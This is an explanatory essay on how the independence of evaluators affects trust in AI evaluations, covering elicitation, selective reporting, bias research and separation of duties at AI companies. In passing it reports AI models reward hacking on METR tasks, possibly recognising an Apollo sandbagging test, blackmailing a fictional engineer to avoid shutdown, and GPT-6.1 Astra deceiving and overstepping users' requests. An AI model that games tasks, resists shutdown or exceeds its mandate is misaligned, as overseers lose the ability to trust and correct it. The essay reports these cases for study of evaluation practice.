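# How the independence of the evaluator affects how far an AI evaluation can be trusted

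## What an AI evaluation is and who takes part in it

An AI evaluation is a test in which somebody gives an AI model a set of tasks, records what it does, and draws a conclusion about what it can do or how it tends to behave. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write text and computer code, and they increasingly work as agents, using software tools over many steps to finish a job. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release. Customers look at the results when they choose a product, and governments want to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

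Nearly all of these people have to take the results on trust because they cannot repeat the tests themselves, and the company that knows most about a model also sells it. At a 2024 workshop Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the AI-testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described standard practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Many of the speakers there wanted more legal protection for outside evaluators and a shared vocabulary, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The vocabulary is still unsettled, and even the word "evaluation" covers at least three activities.

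### Benchmarks, danger tests and reviews of risk reports

An ability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score, used mostly to compare models. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Some benchmarks are multiple choice, while others allow open answers, which a second language model often grades against a written rubric. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near the top, and its scores are misleading if the answers have leaked into a model's training data, which is called contamination.

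Other evaluations test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An ability test might measure whether a model can break into a computer network. A behaviour test measures what the model does when it has some choice in how to act, for instance whether it deceives the people supervising it. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of this testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that both found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers fixed before release. Outside government, Apollo Research specialises in tests for deception, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave.

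Reviewers of a company's own risk report examine the developer's argument that its model is safe enough. They ask for the evidence behind the report and judge whether the conclusion follows. METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI models can complete, does this alongside its own testing. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that the companies' safety arguments are growing more complex and depend increasingly on details of how they trained each model. METR's *Why donate?* also describes an assessment that went beyond single models, the pilot Frontier Risk Report, in which METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployment" by AI agents working inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

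Outsiders need the company's cooperation for some of these activities but not for others. Anyone with an account and some money can run a public benchmark on a released model. A reviewer who wants to check a claim about training or internal security needs documents that only the company has.

### Test setup and elicitation

A score depends on the test setup and on elicitation, as well as on the model. The test setup, also called a harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory, retry rules and scoring rules that the tester uses to run and score the model. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability, for example by rewording instructions or by allowing more computing power and more attempts.

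Both can change the result a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skill in which the testers raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. The institute had therefore measured what the model could do within that budget, and the model could do better with a larger one.

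Scoring decisions matter just as much. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model's raw successes implied that it could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole in the task instead of doing the work. When METR stopped counting those successes, its estimate for the same model and the same answers fell to about 6 hours.

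Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and careless elicitation can make it look stronger. A tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score on a particular set of questions improves may have found prompts that suit only those questions. To avoid this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers tune their setup on roughly 70 to 80% of the questions and report results only on the rest. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Kenya and Singapore. It lists failure to keep the two sets separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

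### The jobs in an evaluation

All of this means that an evaluation involves a string of decisions, and the same people need not make all of them. It helps to list the jobs:

- choosing the question: which ability, danger or claim to examine, and in which model
- writing the test items: the tasks, with their correct answers or grading rubrics
- supplying the model: which version, with which safeguards switched on, and for how long
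- running the test: the setup, the budget and the number of attempts
- scoring: what counts as a success
- paying: for the staff and the computing time
- interpreting: what the scores imply about real abilities or risks
- publishing: what goes into the public report, what stays out, and when it appears

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that developing an evaluation and conducting it can overlap. For example, a tester who rewrites confusing instructions halfway through is doing some of both.

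Interpreting the results can be the hardest part of an evaluation. Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in a scenario where high scores might lead to the model being retrained or kept from release. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway. But Apollo also read the records of the model's reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of these samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. Someone has to decide how reassuring a model's good behaviour is when it may have known it was being observed.

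The work of an evaluation can be divided among organisations, as it was in July 2025, when the International Network's member institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published records credit the lead with running Kenya's tasks. The scoring and analysis also used the lead's instruments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed those records and found no sign that Kenya ran a model itself. The EU's AI Office did roughly the opposite, running tests that others had designed.

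The Kenyan institute had real control over the content of its tasks, shared in the analysis and was credited as an author, but it had almost no control over execution or scoring, so it makes little sense to call it independent or dependent overall. Its limited say over scoring may have mattered, because the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institute was best placed to spot bad scores in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues add that the records cannot show whether the division of work caused those failures, or whether Kenya chose its role.

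That exercise divided the work among public institutes. Outside evaluators and developers also divide evaluation work, with more at stake. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what is published and how people interpret it. An outside team might write its own tasks and score them by its own rules, while the company picks the model version, allows three weeks for testing and approves the final text. That team would be independent in only two of the eight jobs. Control over publication also matters more than control over the supply of the model, because a company can use the first to suppress an unwelcome result but the second only to delay or narrow a test.

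### Developer-run, contracted and independent evaluation

Independence therefore comes in degrees, and on each job separately. Three broad labels are useful all the same.

A developer-run evaluation is a test that a company runs on its own model. A contracted evaluation is a test that an outside body runs under a paid or unpaid agreement with the developer. This includes embedded evaluation, in which the outside staff work inside the developer's offices or systems. An independent evaluation is a test run by a body whose selection, income, methods and publications the developer does not control. Some authors call these first-party, second-party and third-party evaluation. Auditors and inspectors have their own, more formal schemes.

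The phrase "third-party" causes trouble because companies usually apply it to any outsider. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) counts tests by experts whom the company invites as third-party assessments. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI called METR, Apollo Research and the security-testing firm Pattern Labs "independent third party labs", and said in the same answer that it had given its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), likewise treats third-party assessments as something its member firms arrange where they see fit. This usage extends beyond companies. Brundage and colleagues, whose many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, use "third-party" for audits that would rest on deep access to a company's secrets,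 though they also want strict safeguards for the auditors' independence.

Other writers define "third-party" more narrowly. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a spectrum from in-house to contracted to independent evaluation, and use "third-party" only for independent evaluation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the term the same way in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, because they value third parties for their lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developer. They also want the public to know whether a developer pays its outside testers and whether it limits what they may disclose.

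The stricter usage is more informative. Under the looser one, a firm that tests a model for a fee and lets the client edit the report gets the same name as a university group that tests the public version without being asked.

The labels fit individual tests better than they fit organisations. METR relies on donations and turns down those from employees of the leading AI companies, and Barnes wrote that it had not taken payment from those companies for running evaluations. But when METR studies reasoning records that OpenAI has agreed to share, the evaluation is contracted. If METR tests a released model on its own initiative, with its own money and no agreement about what it may publish, the evaluation is independent. Government institutes also move between the categories. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes "testing partnerships" with CAISI and the UK institute,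 and work under such a partnership is contracted even though taxpayers fund the testers.

### Competence, access and a valid method

Whichever of these labels applies, a good evaluation needs competent evaluators, meaning people with the skill to carry out the work. They also need enough access to the model and the facts around it, and a valid method, meaning one that measures what they say it measures. An evaluation can meet any of these requirements without being independent, and being independent doesn't guarantee that it meets any of them.

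Developers have the skill and access to evaluate their own systems, but they lack independence. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, rated companies' internal evaluations as more mature and robust than independent ones at the time, but warned that companies may be more forgiving when they judge themselves. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but see too little to assess the risk.

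Some of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied were independent but had limited resources and access. The team behind SAfriSenti, a benchmark for South African languages, had no external funding, used university hardware supplemented by rented computing, and kept control of its design, data and publication, so it was about as independent as an evaluator can be. But it relied on volunteers to label its data, which limited the scale of the work. None of the benchmarking projects in the study documented access to an unreleased model or to the inner workings of a commercial one, so their evidence came after the companies had decided to release their models.

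Validity is a separate matter. Kalkar and colleagues note that an evaluator may apply a method perfectly even though the method cannot support the conclusion. For example, AfroBench, an African-led benchmark, covers 64 African languages but uses many tasks adapted from English. When a model scores badly, the fault may lie in the model or in the adaptation, and making the evaluator more independent of the developer would not help to tell which.

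Adan and colleagues use "independence" more broadly, to include freedom from undue influence by developers or suppliers of computing power, the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to keep going over time. They have good reason to, since a right to test is of little use to a group that cannot afford to do it. But the broad definition makes it awkward to describe an evaluator that is free from influence but incompetent, and such evaluators surely exist. Separating independence from competence also shows the tension between them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and the evaluators they hire. METR recruits from that pool too. Barnes wrote that following the companies' arguments takes people who might otherwise work at those companies, and that METR has to compete directly with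 the companies to hire and pay them.

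## How an evaluator's stake in the outcome can change the result

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose by what the evaluation finds. It rarely needs to make up numbers to get the result it wants, because testing a model involves dozens of choices with more than one reasonable option. If it always picks the option that suits its interests, it can reach a very different result and still defend each choice.

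### Which result the evaluator wants

Developers want high scores on ability benchmarks because those scores help to sell the model. On a test for dangerous abilities they usually want a low score, since a high one can mean expensive safeguards, a later release or trouble with regulators. (This isn't always so. A company that sells its model to security teams may be quite happy with a high score for hacking.)

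Getting a high benchmark score takes thorough elicitation, but engineers can get a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities just by doing less of it. They might allow one attempt instead of ten, leave out a useful tool, or ignore the model's repeated formatting errors. None of this requires dishonesty, and a busy team with a release date may do all of it without thinking.

### The choices that move a result

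The evaluator's influence begins with the choice of test. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, its safety report included a test on solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have been too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI picked the version for its result. But the equal scores would have helped a developer who wanted to show that a new model was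 no more dangerous than the last one.

Question format also matters in tests of behaviour. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice and as open questions, and the models' measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. With open questions, the models looked less biased and much less sycophantic (prone to telling users what they want to hear). He scored the two formats differently, so the gap reflects the whole procedure and doesn't mean that the models became safer.

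How much elicitation to do is another judgement call. Testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance, so there is "no clear boundary" for how much they should do, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts it. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman gives some examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill when it allowed the model one attempt per task, then later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. On a set of similar tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its Claude models, while METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic cautioned that the figures were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these examples, so they show how far elicitation can move a score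 but give little evidence of how often it does.

An evaluator who wants a high score can also raise the reported result by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, single runs vary around that with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer will publish the first run that reaches 62%. One run has about a 16% chance of reaching 62%, but if the developer is willing to do up to five runs, the chance is about 58%. Debugging can bias the result in a similar way. If testers look for faults in the setup only when a score disappoints them, they will leave in place the faults that raise the score.

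Scoring rules can also give evaluators room to favour a result, because some outcomes are neither clear successes nor clear failures. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to speed up 32 scientific programs. Anthropic's safety system stopped its model Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the tasks. The model scores 59.4% if those runs count as failures and 65.6% if they are excluded. Most of the researchers belong to a team at Tencent, whose Hy models were in the comparison, and they counted the rival model's interrupted runs as failures. But they published both figures, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second either way. The choice of scoring method had bigger effects in Gringras's study. He used a language model to judge the answers, and found that a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

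Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. The results looked more alarming when Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

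The evaluator can still shape the conclusion after the tests are finished. Anthropic said of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test had become so easy that it could no longer rule out dangerous ability. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models dropped this caveat and simply said that the models were below the threshold. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain which results would have led it to conclude that they could.

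Finally, a developer can withhold its results. Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking dangers but did not publish what it found. Readers seldom have another source. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. They also note that developers report inconsistent sets of tests, so it's hard to tell whether a missing result was bad or nobody ran the test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) mentions that selective reporting has also distorted comparisons on Arena, a leaderboard where the public votes between models' answers.

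### Publishing the best of ten

It is possible to calculate what selective publication can do. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all equally good, with a true score of 60%. It tests each variant once, with the same standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and publishes only the best result. If luck affects each run independently and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the highest of ten draws lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So:

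expected published score = 60 + (1.54 × 2) ≈ 63.1

The score has risen by about 3 points even though no variant is better than the others. Most of the gain comes from the first few results. Publishing the better of two results adds 1.1 points on average and publishing the best of five adds 2.3, while going from ten to fourteen adds only another 0.3. On a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would publish the lowest result, which would lower the score by about 3 points.

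A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks without changing anything. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and most of the standard deviations were between 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues measured higher standard deviations, 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Tencent's Hy4-Preview, probably because their benchmark has far fewer tasks. On that benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points less than GPT-6.1 Sol, so publishing only Astra's best run out of ten would probably have put it ahead.

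Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best one is genuine. A reader can't work out how large that part is without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

### Why repeating a biased test does not help

A score is roughly the model's true ability under the stated conditions, plus any bias in the method, plus luck. Averaging over many runs cancels out luck, which raises some scores and lowers others, but not bias, which shifts every score in the same direction.

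If weak elicitation lowers a model's score on a hacking test by 10 points, and luck adds a standard deviation of 2 points to each run, averaging 100 runs reduces the uncertainty due to luck to 0.2 points. The average is still about 10 points too low, but the narrower error bars make it look more trustworthy.

Publishing only the best of ten variants is a partial exception. If someone reruns the winning variant, its score will tend to fall back towards 60%, because its luck won't carry over. But if the developer repeats the whole contest and publishes only the winner, the score will be inflated again.

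To remove a bias, someone has to change whatever causes it, for instance by using a different setup or a different tester. Publishing a study's plan in advance, called pre-registration, also helps because it stops researchers from making choices after they have seen which option they prefer. Gringras pre-registered his main study and counted 29 decisions in the analysis that a researcher could have made in more than one way. Pre-registration can't make the plan itself neutral, because a developer could pre-register a weak test.

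### Bias that evaluators do not notice

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that evaluators don't always know when they are being biased, so even honest ones may be unable to stop.

In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms judged five difficult cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The effect was small, but the manipulation was also weak: the clients were imaginary, nobody had to justify a decision, and the consent form stated that the study was about auditor independence and bias.

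In their next experiment, 112 paid volunteers played buyers, sellers, and agents for each side. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents then gave the researchers a valuation that their clients never saw, and earned extra money if it was close to a neutral expert panel's figure. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

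The agents seem to have come to believe their own side's case. Moore and two of the same colleagues had earlier proposed a theory of how professionals fail to notice such influences, which *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) calls "moral seduction".

How the agents were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client did well, and some could hope for future business. With only 56 agents divided among these groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that a fixed fee won't make an AI evaluator neutral if the evaluator thinks of the developer as its client.

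More recent work on expert witnesses is mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students the same summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the prosecuting side or the court had hired them. Overall ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups. But those who thought they were working for the defence put more weight on the evidence against the child's statement than those on the prosecuting side, and a structured method for comparing explanations didn't correct this. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which experts' risk scores tended to favour the side that hired them, and the effect was larger on a less standardised scale. If AI evaluation is similar, bias should be smallest where a program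 checks a numerical answer and largest where a person reads a transcript and decides whether the model was being deceptive.

An evaluator may favor a client's model out of taste as well as financial interest. Some companies both sell training data to AI developers and run leaderboards that rank the developers' models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worried that such a company's staff would honestly prefer models trained on their own work. They simulated this with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of the staff of two companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of a smaller model on each set. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 51% of comparisons, while Claude preferred that copy in 39%. Neither judge had anything to gain from the result, though human experts might behave differently.

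Hiring can also introduce bias without changing anybody's mind. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that data from real court cases can't show why experts tend to agree with the side that pays them. That side may have swayed them, or it may have picked experts who already agreed. A developer could likewise choose an outside evaluator who is entirely sincere but whose usual methods give low danger scores.

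### How much to believe an interested evaluator

A biased report is still evidence, but how much it should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the evaluator would have been to report the same thing if the truth had been different.

Suppose that out of 1,000 new models, 700 are safe and 300 are dangerous. An independent evaluator reports favourably on 90% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones, which is 630 safe models and 60 dangerous ones. An evaluator with a stake in the outcome reports favourably on 98% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones, which is 686 safe models and 180 dangerous ones.

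| | Independent evaluator | Interested evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable reports on safe models | 630 | 686 |
| Favourable reports on dangerous models | 60 | 180 |
| Probability of safety after a favourable report | 630 / 690 ≈ 0.91 | 686 / 866 ≈ 0.79 |
| Unfavourable reports on safe models | 70 | 14 |
| Unfavourable reports on dangerous models | 240 | 120 |
| Probability of danger after an unfavourable report | 240 / 310 ≈ 0.77 | 120 / 134 ≈ 0.90 |

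A favourable report from the interested evaluator raises the probability of safety from 0.70 to 0.79, but it leaves more than twice as much doubt as one from the independent evaluator. An unfavourable report from the interested evaluator, which lawyers would call an admission against interest, leaves less doubt than one from the independent evaluator. The interested evaluator almost never reports that a safe model is dangerous, so when it does report danger, it is probably right.

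AI companies sometimes make admissions that go against their own interest. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, as Stein-Perlman describes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. This was more convincing than their earlier statements that their models had no such abilities, because it committed them to protecting the models against misuse. The companies also said that their safeguards would block dangerous answers, but that claim was in their interest, and the admission doesn't make it more credible. The Tencent team's benchmark is a milder case. It ranked two Claude agents first and Tencent's own Hy3 last of sixteen, so it is hard to believe that the team designed the test to favour Tencent.

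Relying on admissions of danger would be a mistake, though, because in the example the interested evaluator reports danger for only 120 of the 300 dangerous models and gives the other 180 a favourable report.

### Pressures in the other direction

Developers also have reasons to report accurately, including their reputation. A company that publishes inflated scores will look bad if outsiders run the same test and get lower ones. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that stable outside access to a model makes it harder for its developer to publish only the best runs. Outside checks work well for public benchmarks on released models, but much less well for tests for dangerous capabilities on unreleased ones, where outsiders often have little access and little time, and may be unable to tell that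 the developer's elicitation was weak.

A company that lies to investors or customers about its tests may also end up in court, and some scholars think the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep auditors honest. Moore and colleagues concede that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud, which limits what the experiments can show. But they doubt that the threat of punishment offsets the incentive to please a client, because the benefits of pleasing a client are immediate and certain, while punishment is distant and unlikely. Liability also does little about biases that people don't notice, and most of the choices described above involve no false statement that anyone could sue over.

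Outside evaluators also have interests. An organisation that exists to warn about AI will get more attention, and perhaps more funding, if it finds something alarming. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on whether AI models scheme against their users with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted a positive result, relied on anecdotes and lacked proper control conditions. Summerfield and colleagues saw some of the same weaknesses in the research on scheming. They added that several of the scheming studies were well designed, and that they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously.

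One of the best-known alarming results came from Anthropic, an AI developer. Its researchers gave AI models access to the emails of a fictional man who was having an affair and planning to shut them down, and some of the models tried to blackmail him. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had closed off the harmless options one by one. He wanted "a demo which is as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied to critics that the team had always been open about this, and that the researchers weren't necessarily to blame when others misread the result.

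A demonstration built in this way can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. The reasoning about admissions also applies here, in reverse. If an organisation depends on public alarm for its income, its warnings deserve somewhat less weight, and it is most believable when it looks hard for a danger and reports that it didn't find one.

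## Separation of duties when developers test their own models

Developers have a stake in their own results, but hardly anyone proposes leaving all the testing to outsiders, because developers have advantages as testers. They can examine any version of a model, including half-trained versions and ones without safeguards. They know what has changed since the last model, so they know where to look for problems, and they can start fixing a fault the same day they find it. NTIA adds that internal evaluations tend to improve how a company manages risk, although the improvement depends on who hears about the results and how much management cares.

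Developers can also act on a danger long before release, while an outside evaluator can recommend a pause but not order one. In August 2026 OpenAI ran internal evaluations of Astra, an upcoming model, and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That summer OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

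Separation of duties is meant to keep these advantages while weakening the conflict of interest. It assigns testing a model and judging the results to people who don't build or sell it. Bookkeepers have long worked this way. The clerk who pays the bills doesn't also check the bank statements, so fraud requires an accomplice and a second person can catch honest mistakes.

### How it works inside a company

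The basic step is to have different people build and test the model. Engineers who have spent months training a model tend to test for problems they thought of during training, which they have probably already fixed. A separate team has other ideas about what could go wrong and is less responsible for any failures it finds.

The testers' independence also depends on who they report to. If they report to the executive in charge of the product, the person who promised the launch date also sets their deadlines, budget and pay. A company can avoid this by having the testers report to someone outside the product line, such as a chief risk officer, and by giving them direct access to the board.

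The testers then have to keep their test items away from the people who train the model. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, but a fifth of the test questions have leaked into its training data and it has memorised the answers. Its score will be:

(0.8 × 60) + (0.2 × 100) = 68

A leak from a safety test makes the model look safer than it is, even if nobody cheats, because engineers can train it to behave well in the situations the testers use and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models described a precaution against this. A group outside the development team ran what Google called assurance evaluations on data that the developers never saw, and gave them only general findings. This makes faults harder to fix, because engineers who hear only that a model "does badly on deception" can't read the failed transcripts.

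Whoever decides on the release should see the testers' unedited report. People tend to soften bad news as they pass it up a company. The testers might write that a model lied to its supervisors in 12 runs out of 100, a manager might shorten this to "rare honesty issues", and the chief executive might read only that testing is complete. To prevent this, the testers can send their report directly to the person who decides, and the product team can attach comments but not change the text.

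### The rules that ask for it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers separation in Measure 1.3 of its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from 2023. NIST asks organisations to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both, in regular assessments. A company can therefore meet Measure 1.3 using only employees who didn't build the system. NIST also asks organisations to consult users, outside experts and affected communities "as necessary", but lets each organisation decide what is necessary based on its own tolerance for risk.

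Measure 1.3 does not cover whom the assessors should report to or who should act on their findings. NTIA, by contrast, lists internal review by "a sufficiently empowered decisionmaker" who was not directly involved in developing or operating the system among the things for auditors to check.

Banks have more experience with this than AI companies do, because they have long used statistical models to set loan terms and predict losses. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking such models was a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

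Both letters rest on the idea of "effective challenge". The regulators want critical analysis from people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Standing is easy to forget, but if everybody ignores an independent tester, the bank will go on using the faulty model.

The regulators have become more relaxed about how banks achieve this. SR 11-7 said that the people validating a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it, and no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. SR 26-2 still mentions conflicting incentives between development and validation groups, but says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The regulators have a point, because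 a separate department can approve everything without scrutiny, but outsiders can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review.

The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't apply to a bank's use of a system like ChatGPT. The regulators plan to ask for information about those systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

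Bank validators have another advantage over AI testers because they can compare a model's predictions with what happened. If a model forecasts that 2% of borrowers will default and 5% do, the validators who approved it look bad. An AI company that judges its model unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen may get such clear feedback far too late, or never, so it has to rely more on separation of duties to catch mistakes.

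Many companies also organise their controls by the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and handle its everyday risks. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who set standards, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who answer to the board instead of management and check whether everyone else is doing their job.

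In an AI company, the training and product teams would be the first line and the safety evaluators the second. The internal auditors would check that the evaluators had tested the version the company released, that nobody had altered their report, and that the company had followed its own policy. They wouldn't normally rerun a hacking test. These roles don't fit AI companies perfectly, because a safety department may build a model's safeguards as well as test them, in which case it is reviewing its own work. Safety engineers in other industries also grade how separate an assessor has to be according to the danger involved.

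### Who tests, reviews and decides at the AI companies

The leading developers set out their procedures in safety frameworks, which are published policies for handling severe risks. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test the model and a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the results. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an additional check, a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before the company's own staff start using a model. OpenAI also had internal and external testers try to get around GPT-6 Astra's safeguards.

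The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who read a report on the model's abilities along with comments from other staff. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils review and approve the company's response when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all partly separate the engineers who train a model from the people who approve it. But the reviewers are employees, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, has a large say in the decision.

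Other developers promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic got 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most of the frameworks left unclear who had the final say or could veto a release.

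A hypothetical company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. So most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. However, Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written down. A company could therefore lose points for not mentioning a good internal auditor, or gain them for a risk officer whom nobody listens to.

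### GPT-6.1 Astra and the resignation of David Robinson

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra gives some idea of how internal testing works under pressure. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, that the model had gone beyond what its users asked for without checking back with them.

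OpenAI had strong reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and it expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Cancelling the launch went against these interests, so it is fairly good evidence that the tests could produce a bad result and that the safety staff had enough influence to get the company to act on it.

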